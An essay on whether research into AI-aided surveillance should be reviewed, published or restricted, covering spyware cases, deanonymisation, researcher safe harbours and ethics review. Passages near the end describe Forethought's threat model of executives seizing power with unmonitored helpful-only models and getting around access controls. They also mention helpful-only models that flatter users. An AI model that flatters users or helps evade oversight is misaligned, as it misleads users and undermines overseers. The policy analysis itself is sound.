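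Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the records. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the arrangement (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. In a letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. They included the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

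The framework covers products, and nothing public suggests that academics must submit papers under it. But it gives an intelligence agency an early look at systems that could help it hack or analyse intercepted material. Keeping the tests secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model to pass them. This does not explain why the public can't know which companies take part or what law authorises the arrangement. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and publish the rule that determines which models they examine.

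### How review could increase the harm

Suppose a government requires researchers to submit studies of AI-aided surveillance before publication, and a team submits a new way to identify anonymous writers.

1. Reviewers can't judge the method without reading it, so the government receives it before websites, journalists or the people at risk.
2. The researchers stay silent during the review. Exiles go on writing as before, websites don't change what they reveal about users, and courts and reporters don't know that there is anything to ask about.
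3. The security service of the same government can use the method in the meantime, on people who still trust the old protection.
4. If the review ends in a ban, this advantage could last until somebody else discovers the method.

In that case, review would do more harm than immediate publication, and more than if nobody had done the study. This argument assumes that the finding is new to the government, that the government is willing to misuse it, and that people at risk can protect themselves once they know. In the Progressive case, the information was not new to the government. The third assumption is doubtful for someone who has already published hundreds of posts under a pseudonym, although a warning could still lead that person to delete some of them or stop adding clues.

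Whether the second assumption holds depends on which government does the reviewing. A US agency has little reason to help China find Uyghur exiles, so it might reasonably be trusted to protect a study that would mainly help Chinese security services, but it would be a poor choice to protect one about what American police could learn from phone location records. Many methods would help both Chinese security services and American police, and a US reviewer would see the foreign danger more readily than the domestic one.

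None of the American precedents shows an agency targeting critics with a method it learned from a manuscript submitted for review. Such use would probably stay secret, so the lack of examples is only weak reassurance. There is better evidence that review can suppress or delay accounts of the government's own conduct, as in the cases of Fallon and Soufan. A study showing that a country's own police use a chatbot to compile files on protesters would face the same risk.

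### How far the replies hold

Hostile foreign states read research papers too, and officials fear they may also steal unpublished work. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials worried China could take the companies' results and use them to advance its own work on breaking encryption. This is a good reason to guard the details of an unpatched weakness and delay publication while users move to something safer.

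The reply weakens as the delay grows. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third laboratory may well find them too. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and another Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Defenders can also do much less with the extra time when a method has no fix, as with identifying people from ordinary posts. Fear of theft is a reason for better security at the laboratory, but it does not by itself explain why an agency that breaks codes should receive the method.

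Governments hold some threat information that nobody else has. In the 1970s the NSA helped design a national encryption standard and strengthened part of it against an attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. Outsiders had suspected that the changes hid a weakness. But the agency had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. Some of the agency's advice was useful and some served its own interests, and for years outsiders had trouble telling which was which.

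VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models thoroughly, and a researcher who needs to know whether a foreign service already uses a method may have no one else to ask. This supports asking an agency for advice more than letting it control publication. An agency can often answer such a question from a general description, without the working code. It is least reliable on whether its own government already uses the method, because it has reason to keep that secret. A reviewer outside the government could ask for the agency's advice and make the publication decision itself.

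Legislatures and courts can restrain an agency, and they have sometimes done so in cryptography. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence to publish the code of an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later agreed to hear the case again, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

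Just Security argues that if the government required permits for AI models without a law authorising it, courts would quickly stop it. The Harvard Law Review also finds export controls a strained legal basis for the action against Anthropic. Both arguments help only if someone sues. Bernstein had a formal rule to challenge and no products that depended on the government's goodwill. A company that receives a confidential request to pause its research has no published order to challenge in court, and it may depend on the same government for contracts and permission to release its next model. People whose messages or identities are at risk can't sue over a finding they have never heard of.

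The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, but that wouldn't necessarily cover a finding that an agency had asked researchers to keep quiet. Legislators could require agencies to report every such request to a committee, and could set a deadline when the request expires unless a court extends it. Someone outside the agency could then examine a record of the request, even while the method stayed secret.

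## Does publication help the powerful or the people they target?

A government that reviews a surveillance study before publication could get a head start in using its method. Publishing the study immediately prevents this, but also gives the method to every other government. Whether this does more good than harm depends mainly on how many readers who did not already have the method would misuse it, and on whether anyone can protect the targets once the danger is known. The case for publication is therefore stronger when researchers expose surveillance that is already happening than when they develop a new way to do it.

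### What attackers and defenders learn

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Some researchers who released similar models replied with the argument from computer security that defenders need to hear about a weakness because attackers will find it anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether that argument holds for AI research.

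Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Others lack the skills or money to use it even after reading it. Publication most helps attackers between these extremes, who can apply a finding but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall within it depends on what researchers publish. An original idea can help even a very capable organisation, while working code helps weaker organisations most, since stronger ones could write it themselves.

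Defenders also differ in what they already know and what they can use, but they also need a protection that works and that people can adopt at a reasonable cost. Such a protection usually exists for software flaws, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

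Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits social habits that people can't easily give up. In one case, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice for a fraudulent phone call, but recognising people by voice is too useful to abandon. Lermen and colleagues' deanonymisation method similarly exploits the habit of making personal remarks, and no software update can remove years of those remarks from every archive.

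They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not measure this, and they left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. They also rejected the defence that somebody else will soon publish the same finding. If every team reasons that way, all of them publish, so each researcher should ask what the whole field should do. That is a good rule while a method remains unpublished. Once another team's paper is online, keeping quiet protects fewer people, although a clearer or more complete second paper can still help an attacker.

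### Large services, small services and vendors

A large, well-equipped security service probably gains least from a published method, because its engineers could develop the method themselves and may already have done so. When Anthropic described the Chinese operation that compiled dossiers on religious leaders, it told the operators little new but alerted the communities they were watching. A large service can still miss a good idea, but publishing only the conclusion would not delay it for long, because it is the reader most able to reconstruct the method.

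A poorly equipped state is more likely to be in the Goldilocks zone. It may have legal powers and access to phone and identity records but lack only the technique. AI has extended the zone since Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper, because a model can now turn a written description into working software, as in the Malian case. Models also make independent discovery easier, which should reduce the effect of any one paper. It is unclear which change matters more.

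Commercial vendors have staff who can understand research and a financial reason to look for new methods. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports that Candiru, an Israeli spyware company, allegedly hired an advertising firm to infect devices through online ads. Vendors can also sell one method to many customers, so a state that could not apply the research itself can buy the result as a product. Google's *Buying Spying* blames such companies for the spread of dangerous hacking tools.

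Vendors are also easier to punish than the governments that buy from them. Ronald Deibert told a Canadian parliamentary committee that distance and sovereign immunity often shield foreign governments from the people they attack (*The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert, 2026). Deibert directs Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. A company may have foreign suppliers, bank accounts and executives who travel, so exposure can harm it more than it harms a ministry.

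### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on who gains. Suppose 45 security services persecute exiles, five advanced and 40 weaker, and each does one unit of harm a year. Researchers then discover a new way to identify anonymous critics.

If they publish everything, each advanced service does an extra 0.02 units of harm and each weaker one an extra 0.2. The total extra harm is 5 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.2 = 8.1 units. Publication may also lead to protective measures, such as websites revealing less about their users. Suppose these measures have a 50% chance of working and would avert 15% of the original 45 units if they did. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.15 × 45, or about 3.4 units, so full publication leaves the exiles 4.7 units worse off.

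The researchers could instead publish the conclusion without the method. Suppose this cuts the added harm to a tenth, because most of the weaker services can't reconstruct the method. Suppose it also keeps 80% of the benefit, because exiles and websites mainly need to know that the danger exists. The exiles would then be 1.9 units better off.

| What the researchers publish | Extra harm for each weaker service under full publication | Total added harm | Expected harm averted | Net effect on exiles |
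|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.2 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 worse |
| Conclusion only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 better |
| Everything | 0.05 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 better |
| Conclusion only | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 better |

The last two rows assume that the weaker services gain much less, perhaps because most of them already have the method or lack the data to use it. Full publication then also does more good than harm, although publishing only the conclusion is still better. Full publication breaks even when each weaker service gains an extra 0.08 units. No one has measured this gain for any real service, so two careful researchers could disagree about publishing simply because they guess differently about its size.

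The advantage of withholding the method also depends on the other assumptions. If protective measures have less than a 15% chance of working, publishing even the conclusion alone does more harm than good. A vendor could also reconstruct the method and sell it, and each buyer would then do the full extra 0.2 units of harm. Once 11 of the 40 weaker services had bought it, the exiles would be worse off than if the researchers had published nothing.

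### Does open research reach surveillance companies?

The example holds only if people who build surveillance systems read and use published research. The largest study of this question concerns computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

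Half of the 1990s papers cited in patents were cited in at least one surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the share was 79%. Patents also cited far more papers from the later decade, so the number cited in surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840. The researchers found the same pattern across most universities, companies and countries, and concluded that contributing to surveillance is normal in the field.

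But their definition of a surveillance patent was very broad. A patent qualified if it contained any one of 57 words, including "hand", "office", "street", "friend" and "ad", so one that used the phrase "on the other hand" would presumably have counted. The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped the words that seemed unreliable, but that is a small check for a count of thousands. If patents became longer over the period, the share containing at least one of the words would also have risen for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

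Kalluri and colleagues' close reading of 100 papers and 100 patents is better evidence. They judged that 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents involved extracting data about human bodies or body parts. Those figures include harmless uses, such as detecting pedestrians for a driverless car, because they define surveillance as gathering data that someone can connect to other people, whatever the purpose.

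The study therefore supports the assumption that commercial developers find and use open research. It cannot show how much harm publication added, because the companies might have developed similar methods without the papers, and a patent does not prove that anyone built the system. The study also does not cover security services that keep their inventions secret. Most of the papers introduced general techniques rather than testing misuse, so the 79% figure does not estimate how often a misuse study would help an abuser.

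The study itself shows that a conclusion can inform the public without giving surveillance companies much new information. According to Trinity College Dublin, it found that Microsoft produced the most research cited in surveillance patents, followed by Carnegie Mellon University. Abeba Birhane, a co-author at Trinity, hopes activists will use the findings to demand change.

### What exposing spyware achieved

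The example also assumes that publication leads to protection. The best evidence on whether it does comes from spyware, software that secretly gives an operator access to a phone's messages, camera and microphone. Companies such as Israel's NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, sell it to governments. Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and others have repeatedly exposed its use against journalists and dissidents.

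Technical fixes came fastest. On September 6, 2023, Apple and Citizen Lab reported a flaw in how Google's Chrome browser handled a common image format. Google released a fix five days later and initially withheld details of the attacks, as The Hacker News reported in *Google Rushes to Patch Critical Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (2023). Exposure has also helped individual victims. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) describes people in Italy who gave investigators their phones to examine after receiving warnings from WhatsApp or Apple. The investigators sent Apple details of one attempted infection, and Apple confirmed that a new version of the iPhone's software blocked the attack.

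Legal remedies took much longer. Citizen Lab discovered in 2018 that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phones of Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in London. In January 2026 the High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay him more than £3 million. The following month a Greek court convicted four executives linked to the spyware company Intellexa. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) calls this Europe's first criminal conviction of its kind. The executives' sentences are suspended while they appeal, and the people who ordered the surveillance have not been identified.

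Under President Biden, the US government responded with sanctions, visa restrictions and a ban on federal agencies buying spyware that posed security or human rights risks. Deibert says that investigations such as Citizen Lab's helped bring about such measures. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because officials can hardly punish misuse that nobody has detected.

Exposure did not stop the spyware industry. Misbar's *Apple and Google issue global alerts* (2025) reports that Intellexa's spyware kept working despite US sanctions, citing an investigation of leaked company documents. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports Serbia's student protest movement. Deibert also says that the US government has gone from restricting spyware companies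 to giving them contracts for immigration enforcement. Rijtano found that victims in Spain and Hungary can't learn even basic facts about the surveillance because the authorities cite national security.

Nobody knows how many attacks would have taken place without the fixes, warnings and court cases, so the harm they averted cannot be measured. But they show that publication can protect people when a company controls the vulnerable product and can update it quickly. Timing also matters, because a service can use a published method as soon as it has built the tool, whereas Al-Masarir waited about eight years for his judgment. The invented example counts both effects as though they happened in the same year, which makes publication look better than it would for a method with no quick fix.

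Spyware investigators also have a stronger case for publishing than researchers who invent a method, because the attack they describe is already in use and continued secrecy mainly protects whoever is using it. The same reasoning applies to the misuse reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. It applies to a new deanonymisation technique only if there are signs that security services already use something similar.

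### Evidence without the method

The spyware cases also test how much benefit remains when the method stays secret. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO for using its servers to send Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to the digital rights organisation Access Now. In October 2025 a federal judge in California barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, but cut the jury's punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

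In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of breaking the order by trying to trick users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). Its evidence came from a single security engineer, who described 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp would not explain exactly how he had found them, because spyware companies could use the explanation to avoid detection. In October the judge ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing, and said that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

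WhatsApp was protecting a detection method, but researchers who withhold an attack method would have a similar problem in court. The conclusion alone may be enough for an exile deciding whether to delete old posts, or for a website that can run its own tests, but a judge deciding whether a company broke the law needs to see how the investigators reached it. In the example, publishing only the conclusion is worthwhile if it keeps at least 24% of the benefit. It probably keeps more than that when most of the benefit comes from warnings, but perhaps less when the benefit depends on winning a lawsuit.

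Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring platforms to reveal their detection methods would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her warning goes too far, since WhatsApp had already won the main case, but the ruling gives spyware companies a reason to make their activity impossible to prove without secrets that a platform won't reveal.

### AI's errors and the cost of exaggeration

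Publication can also harm people by frightening them. Citizen Lab interviewed exiles who had faced digital attacks. Many had isolated themselves because they were afraid to speak up or to contact others in their diaspora communities, and some had given up devices or apps they weren't sure were safe. A paper that makes AI surveillance look more reliable than it is could silence people in the same way, even if it gives security services no usable method.

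Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a *Journal of Democracy* article, that rulers benefit from such exaggeration. They call it the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. If people believe AI sees everything, they censor themselves and the state has less work to do. Anastasopoulos and Lian want researchers and campaigners to explain what the technology can't do and publicise its failures.

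They argue that some of those failures are unavoidable. A system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold flags more innocent people, whose anger may turn into protest, while a high one misses real opponents. Suppose a system that is right 99% of the time scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats to the regime. It will probably find all ten, but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Citizens also adapt, for instance by using coded language, and officials distort the data to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly changed bank customers' covid health codes to red to stop them travelling to a protest, which showed people that the system could be manipulated for political ends.

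The arithmetic is correct for a single scan, but a security service can check the results. If it gave everyone flagged a second test, also 99% accurate and independent of the first, only about 100 innocent people would remain alongside the ten real opponents. Real tests would not be fully independent, since the same misleading evidence could cause errors in both, so more innocent people would remain. Even so, checking 10,000 people would cost at most $40,000 at the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid for a different task. Cheap AI therefore makes false alarms less of an obstacle than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest.

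The best reply to their argument starts from their own concession that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. Transnational repression often begins with one. The operators in Anthropic's reports were mostly watching known communities and critics, so they did not have to find ten dissidents among a million strangers. Deibert expects AI to make such targeting faster and more precise.

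A government may also accept the errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Iran's street cameras failed to stop women from defying the compulsory hijab, and that the regime survived the January 2026 uprising through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. The technology's weaknesses did not protect those protesters. Errors also endanger anyone whom a system wrongly identifies as a dissident.

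Their advice about exaggeration is still sound, and it applies to researchers as much as to governments. Lermen and colleagues reported their agent's mistakes as well as its successes, and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. That error rate gives a court or an employer a reason to doubt an accusation based on such a match. A security service could also use it to decide how far to trust the tool. But unlike most exiles, the service could measure the error rate itself by testing the tool on people whose names it already knows.

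## Who should approve and run these studies?

A security service needs no outside permission to measure how often its AI tools identify the wrong person. Academic researchers making the same measurement may need a company's permission to test its model and a university's approval to work with people's data. The company can refuse because the results might embarrass it, and the university's ethics board may have no authority to consider what a government could do with the results. The most promising remedy is for funders to withhold money for risky studies until an independent panel accepts the safeguards, and for companies to give researchers access on terms that the companies do not set alone.

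### Access for outside researchers

Researchers can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, but testing the strongest commercial models is subject to the companies' terms. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that these terms forbid researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Anyone who does so risks a ban or a lawsuit. Hussain and Vincent tested ChatGPT without logging in, so they had no account that could be banned.

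Companies have some reason to be cautious, because a researcher who asks a model to compile files on protesters looks much like a police analyst who asks for the same thing. A university address does not rule out misuse, since Anthropic linked one of the users it caught targeting private citizens to a Chinese police academy.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two promises that companies could make to good-faith researchers. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue researchers who follow established practice for disclosing security flaws, and a *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to close their accounts. Most importantly, the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection.

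HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorised, to exempt it from conflicting terms of service and not to take legal action over it. This removes the usual reason for closing a researcher's account. But the promise binds only companies that choose to make it, and it covers only research that people report to them while the programme is active.

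US law gives researchers less certainty. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. It is unclear how far that policy covers someone who tests whether a chatbot will help repress people, because such a test need not expose a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to exempt AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the law did not apply to common testing techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says researchers could cite this reasoning if threatened with legal action, but that other techniques may still be illegal.

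These protections don't give researchers a helpful-only model, and companies rarely share one with outsiders. The models that exist are also imperfect for testing. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that some still refuse certain requests, and that most are hard to steer and tend to flatter the user. Leftover refusals would make a model look less dangerous than it is. Flattery could make it look more dangerous if the model praises a poor surveillance plan and the tester believes it. The same study found that better training can reduce these problems.

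The technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to leaving such decisions to companies. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but warns that a few firms are coming to decide who can work on the most advanced systems and what research those people may do. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the idea that the only alternative to this control is to let powerful open models spread without oversight.

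Supervised access is a reasonable middle course for misuse research. The company would keep the helpful-only model on its own servers, record what testers do with it and have people read a sample of the records. An outside body would choose the testers. The records would be sensitive because they would contain the researchers' methods and the model's most useful answers, so the company would also need rules on which of its staff could read them.

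### Companies as researchers and as risks

AI companies have the best evidence on misuse because they can read their customers' conversations and test models that nobody else has. They could also misuse those models themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that a company's leaders could use exclusive access to very advanced AI to seize control of a country.

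They argue that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or alert the press. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials. Access to it may also become concentrated, because development costs are rising and only a few companies can afford to compete. Within those companies, chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal risk. As AI takes over the work of AI researchers, fewer employees would need the strongest model, so fewer could notice what the leaders were doing with it. The leaders could then use it to plan strategy, persuade the public or hack into military systems, while hiding how capable it was.

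Davidson and his co-authors say this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk for the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached it partly by supposing that two necessary steps were each 40% likely, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher because a coup could start in either a company or the government.

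The case for outside oversight does not depend on that estimate. An executive with an unmonitored helpful-only model could already use it to identify an anonymous critic or search employees' messages for a journalist's source. Davidson sees few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. Part of the forecast about access has also come true. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws, to its own staff, some customers and partners who would use it for defence. The precaution was sensible, but it let one company decide who could protect themselves first.

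Forethought suggests that companies could avoid training helpful-only models, which lack guardrails, so that no executive could demand one. The main argument against this is that evaluators need them. Anthropic, for example, tested several helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while developing it. A company could compromise by making such a version for a particular evaluation and deleting it afterwards.

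Deleting the unrestricted model would help less than it seems to, because technical staff often retrain models during ordinary research and could recreate it. Forethought also warns that if a company officially gives nobody access, its security must be impossible to get around, because anyone who did get around it would have sole use of the model, which is the most dangerous arrangement. Forethought recommends requiring several people to approve access, logging all use and designing security that also stops the most senior executives. For misuse studies, this favours letting several independent groups use a small number of monitored models over imposing a ban that only insiders could break.

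Outsiders also need to know whether such controls work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. It proposes that companies report their defences to regulators in confidence, because a public account could help an insider defeat them. If the regulator belongs to a government that wants the same model for its own purposes, confidentiality could protect both the company and the government from scrutiny. Forethought therefore proposes also informing independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties.

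### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people who know that a company's leaders are misusing a model, so Forethought recommends whistleblower protection in case other checks fail. Existing protections cover catastrophic accidents better than surveillance.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, protects safety staff at companies that develop the most powerful models if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or a manager. But the act defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who learned that an executive was using a helpful-only model to track journalists would probably have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which would help only if the employee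 had good reason to think the tracking was illegal.

The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act bans some surveillance practices, such as indiscriminately scraping photographs to build facial recognition databases, but exempts systems used only for national security. An engineer who objects to a tool built for an intelligence service may therefore have no breach of the Act to report.

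The United States has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced one with support from both parties in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith, even if they cannot prove that anyone broke the law (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). Covering contractors matters here because outside evaluators often work under contract. A worker punished for reporting to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager could get the job back and receive double the lost pay (Legisletter, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to a committee the day it was introduced.

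The Justice Department would be a poor place to report a company helping federal police misuse a model, so the option of going to Congress is important. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, also wants the bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Public disclosures could spread a harmful method, but in most cases an employee could reveal what the company did without explaining the technique.

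### What university ethics boards may consider

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve most research on people. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs them, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation grew out of medical abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, so it focuses on protecting participants.

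There is also a good reason to limit a board's authority. Nearly every action could harm somebody, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* acknowledges, so a board that could consider any distant consequence could block almost anything. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example of long-range effects. If boards could consider such effects, a nervous state university might reject a study of how police use chatbots because the findings could lead to new restrictions on the police.

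An institutional review board (IRB) will check whether volunteers agreed to let an AI agent analyse their posts, but it will not weigh how the finished method could harm exiles who never took part. Many boards will decline to review a study that involves only software, such as a test of ChatGPT's answers.

Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. Applicants to participating grant programmes describe the risks their project poses to society, to vulnerable groups and to other countries, and commit to ways of reducing them. After the funder chooses proposals on merit, at least two faculty members from different fields review each selected proposal, and the panel may ask for changes. Reviewers and researchers usually exchange comments over one or two weeks, and the funder does not release the money until the review is finished.

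Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report on the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a further response on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey of researchers on the small projects, 58% of respondents thought the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. Researchers from only 23 projects replied, so the share reporting an influence could plausibly be from 37% to 77% in a larger group. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, which probably made the answers more favourable.

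Two of the projects raised a danger that concerns surveillance researchers. One team wanted to detect stress at work without attaching anything to the body. It recognised that repressive governments and employers might use the technology, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the team explained how it would protect its data. It later agreed to describe the privacy features in every paper, though an employer could still build a version without those features.

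The other team planned to use AI to analyse images of the Earth for environmental purposes. It argued that its models would add little to mass surveillance because authoritarian states already had the resources to collect such data, but it offered no measurement to support this. The panel noticed the gap and suggested finding out how people in each area were already being watched, but it recommended the project without requiring a reply. Reviewers of a surveillance study would need to insist on an answer before recommending it.

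By November 2024 the ESR had examined more than 160 proposals. Reviewers or applicants had identified deliberate misuse as a risk in 61% of the AI projects and loss of privacy in 45%, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. These high figures show that the process gets such risks discussed. They also suggest that "could someone misuse this?" is too broad a question for deciding which projects need intensive review. DURC committees would have a similar problem with a list that covers ordinary computer science.

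The ESR works because researchers need the money, so it has no influence over people with other funding. The grant programme, not the panel, makes the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues also call the absence of community representatives an obvious limitation. Few other funders demand as much of applicants. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that major public funders in the United States and Europe ask applicants how their work will affect society, but focus mostly on benefits, so applicants have little incentive to volunteer the harms.

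### What conference reviewers catch

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers can flag ethical concerns. By then, the team has usually collected its data, built its system and run its experiments. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happened to flagged submissions at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's largest. They found 2,498 such submissions, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the total, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

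The researchers traced 446 of these papers to later public versions and compared the two.

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

The research itself stayed the same in 83% of cases. In most of the 25 review histories that the team read in full, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Reviewers at the next conference might never learn that anyone had objected.

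The 83% figure does not mean that 83% of flags failed. Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and they did not study papers that authors improved before acceptance. Some authors may also have changed nothing because the reviewer was wrong or because they had already taken the precaution. The study is still good evidence that rejection alone seldom leads authors to redesign their work.

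Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics review before the main experiments and a confidential record of earlier flags for resubmitted papers. Early review would suit surveillance research for the same reasons as in biology. The record would make it harder for authors to seek out a more lenient conference, but they would need a way to contest mistaken or politically motivated flags, which could otherwise count against them indefinitely.

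### When the police help to run the study

Approval means little if the people who give it answer to the authority whose conduct is in question. Since 2020, several journals have retracted genetics papers that used DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. Police there have collected DNA on a large scale and could use it to identify and track people. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven, led the campaign for journals to investigate such papers. He told Retraction Watch (2020) that more than 100 papers on the forensic genetics of highly vulnerable minorities had at least one author from the Chinese police.

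One of these papers stated that an ethics committee had approved the study, but the corresponding author later admitted to the publisher that this was untrue. In December 2021, *Human Genetics* retracted another study over doubts about whether the participants had given informed consent. The retraction followed a two-year campaign by Moreau, according to The Intercept (2021). One of the study's co-authors was Li Caixia, the chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*.

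Other papers appeared to have all the right documents. One team took blood from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa and reported that everyone had consented in writing and that a university ethics committee had approved the work. The journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, later found that the consent documents did not match the research. It retracted this and 17 other papers in 2024, almost three years after Moreau first raised concerns. Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend* reports that eight members of the journal's editorial board had resigned in the meantime.

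Moreau argues that consent cannot be free when the police are involved. But the publisher MDPI found no ethical flaws in seven papers that he questioned, and Dennis McNevin, an Australian co-author of another disputed paper, said that police often help with this kind of research (Pesquisa FAPESP). Police involvement may not be enough to condemn a study where people can safely refuse. A Uyghur or Tibetan who could be detained has much less freedom to refuse, and neither a signed consent form nor a committee's approval can show that the person had a real choice.

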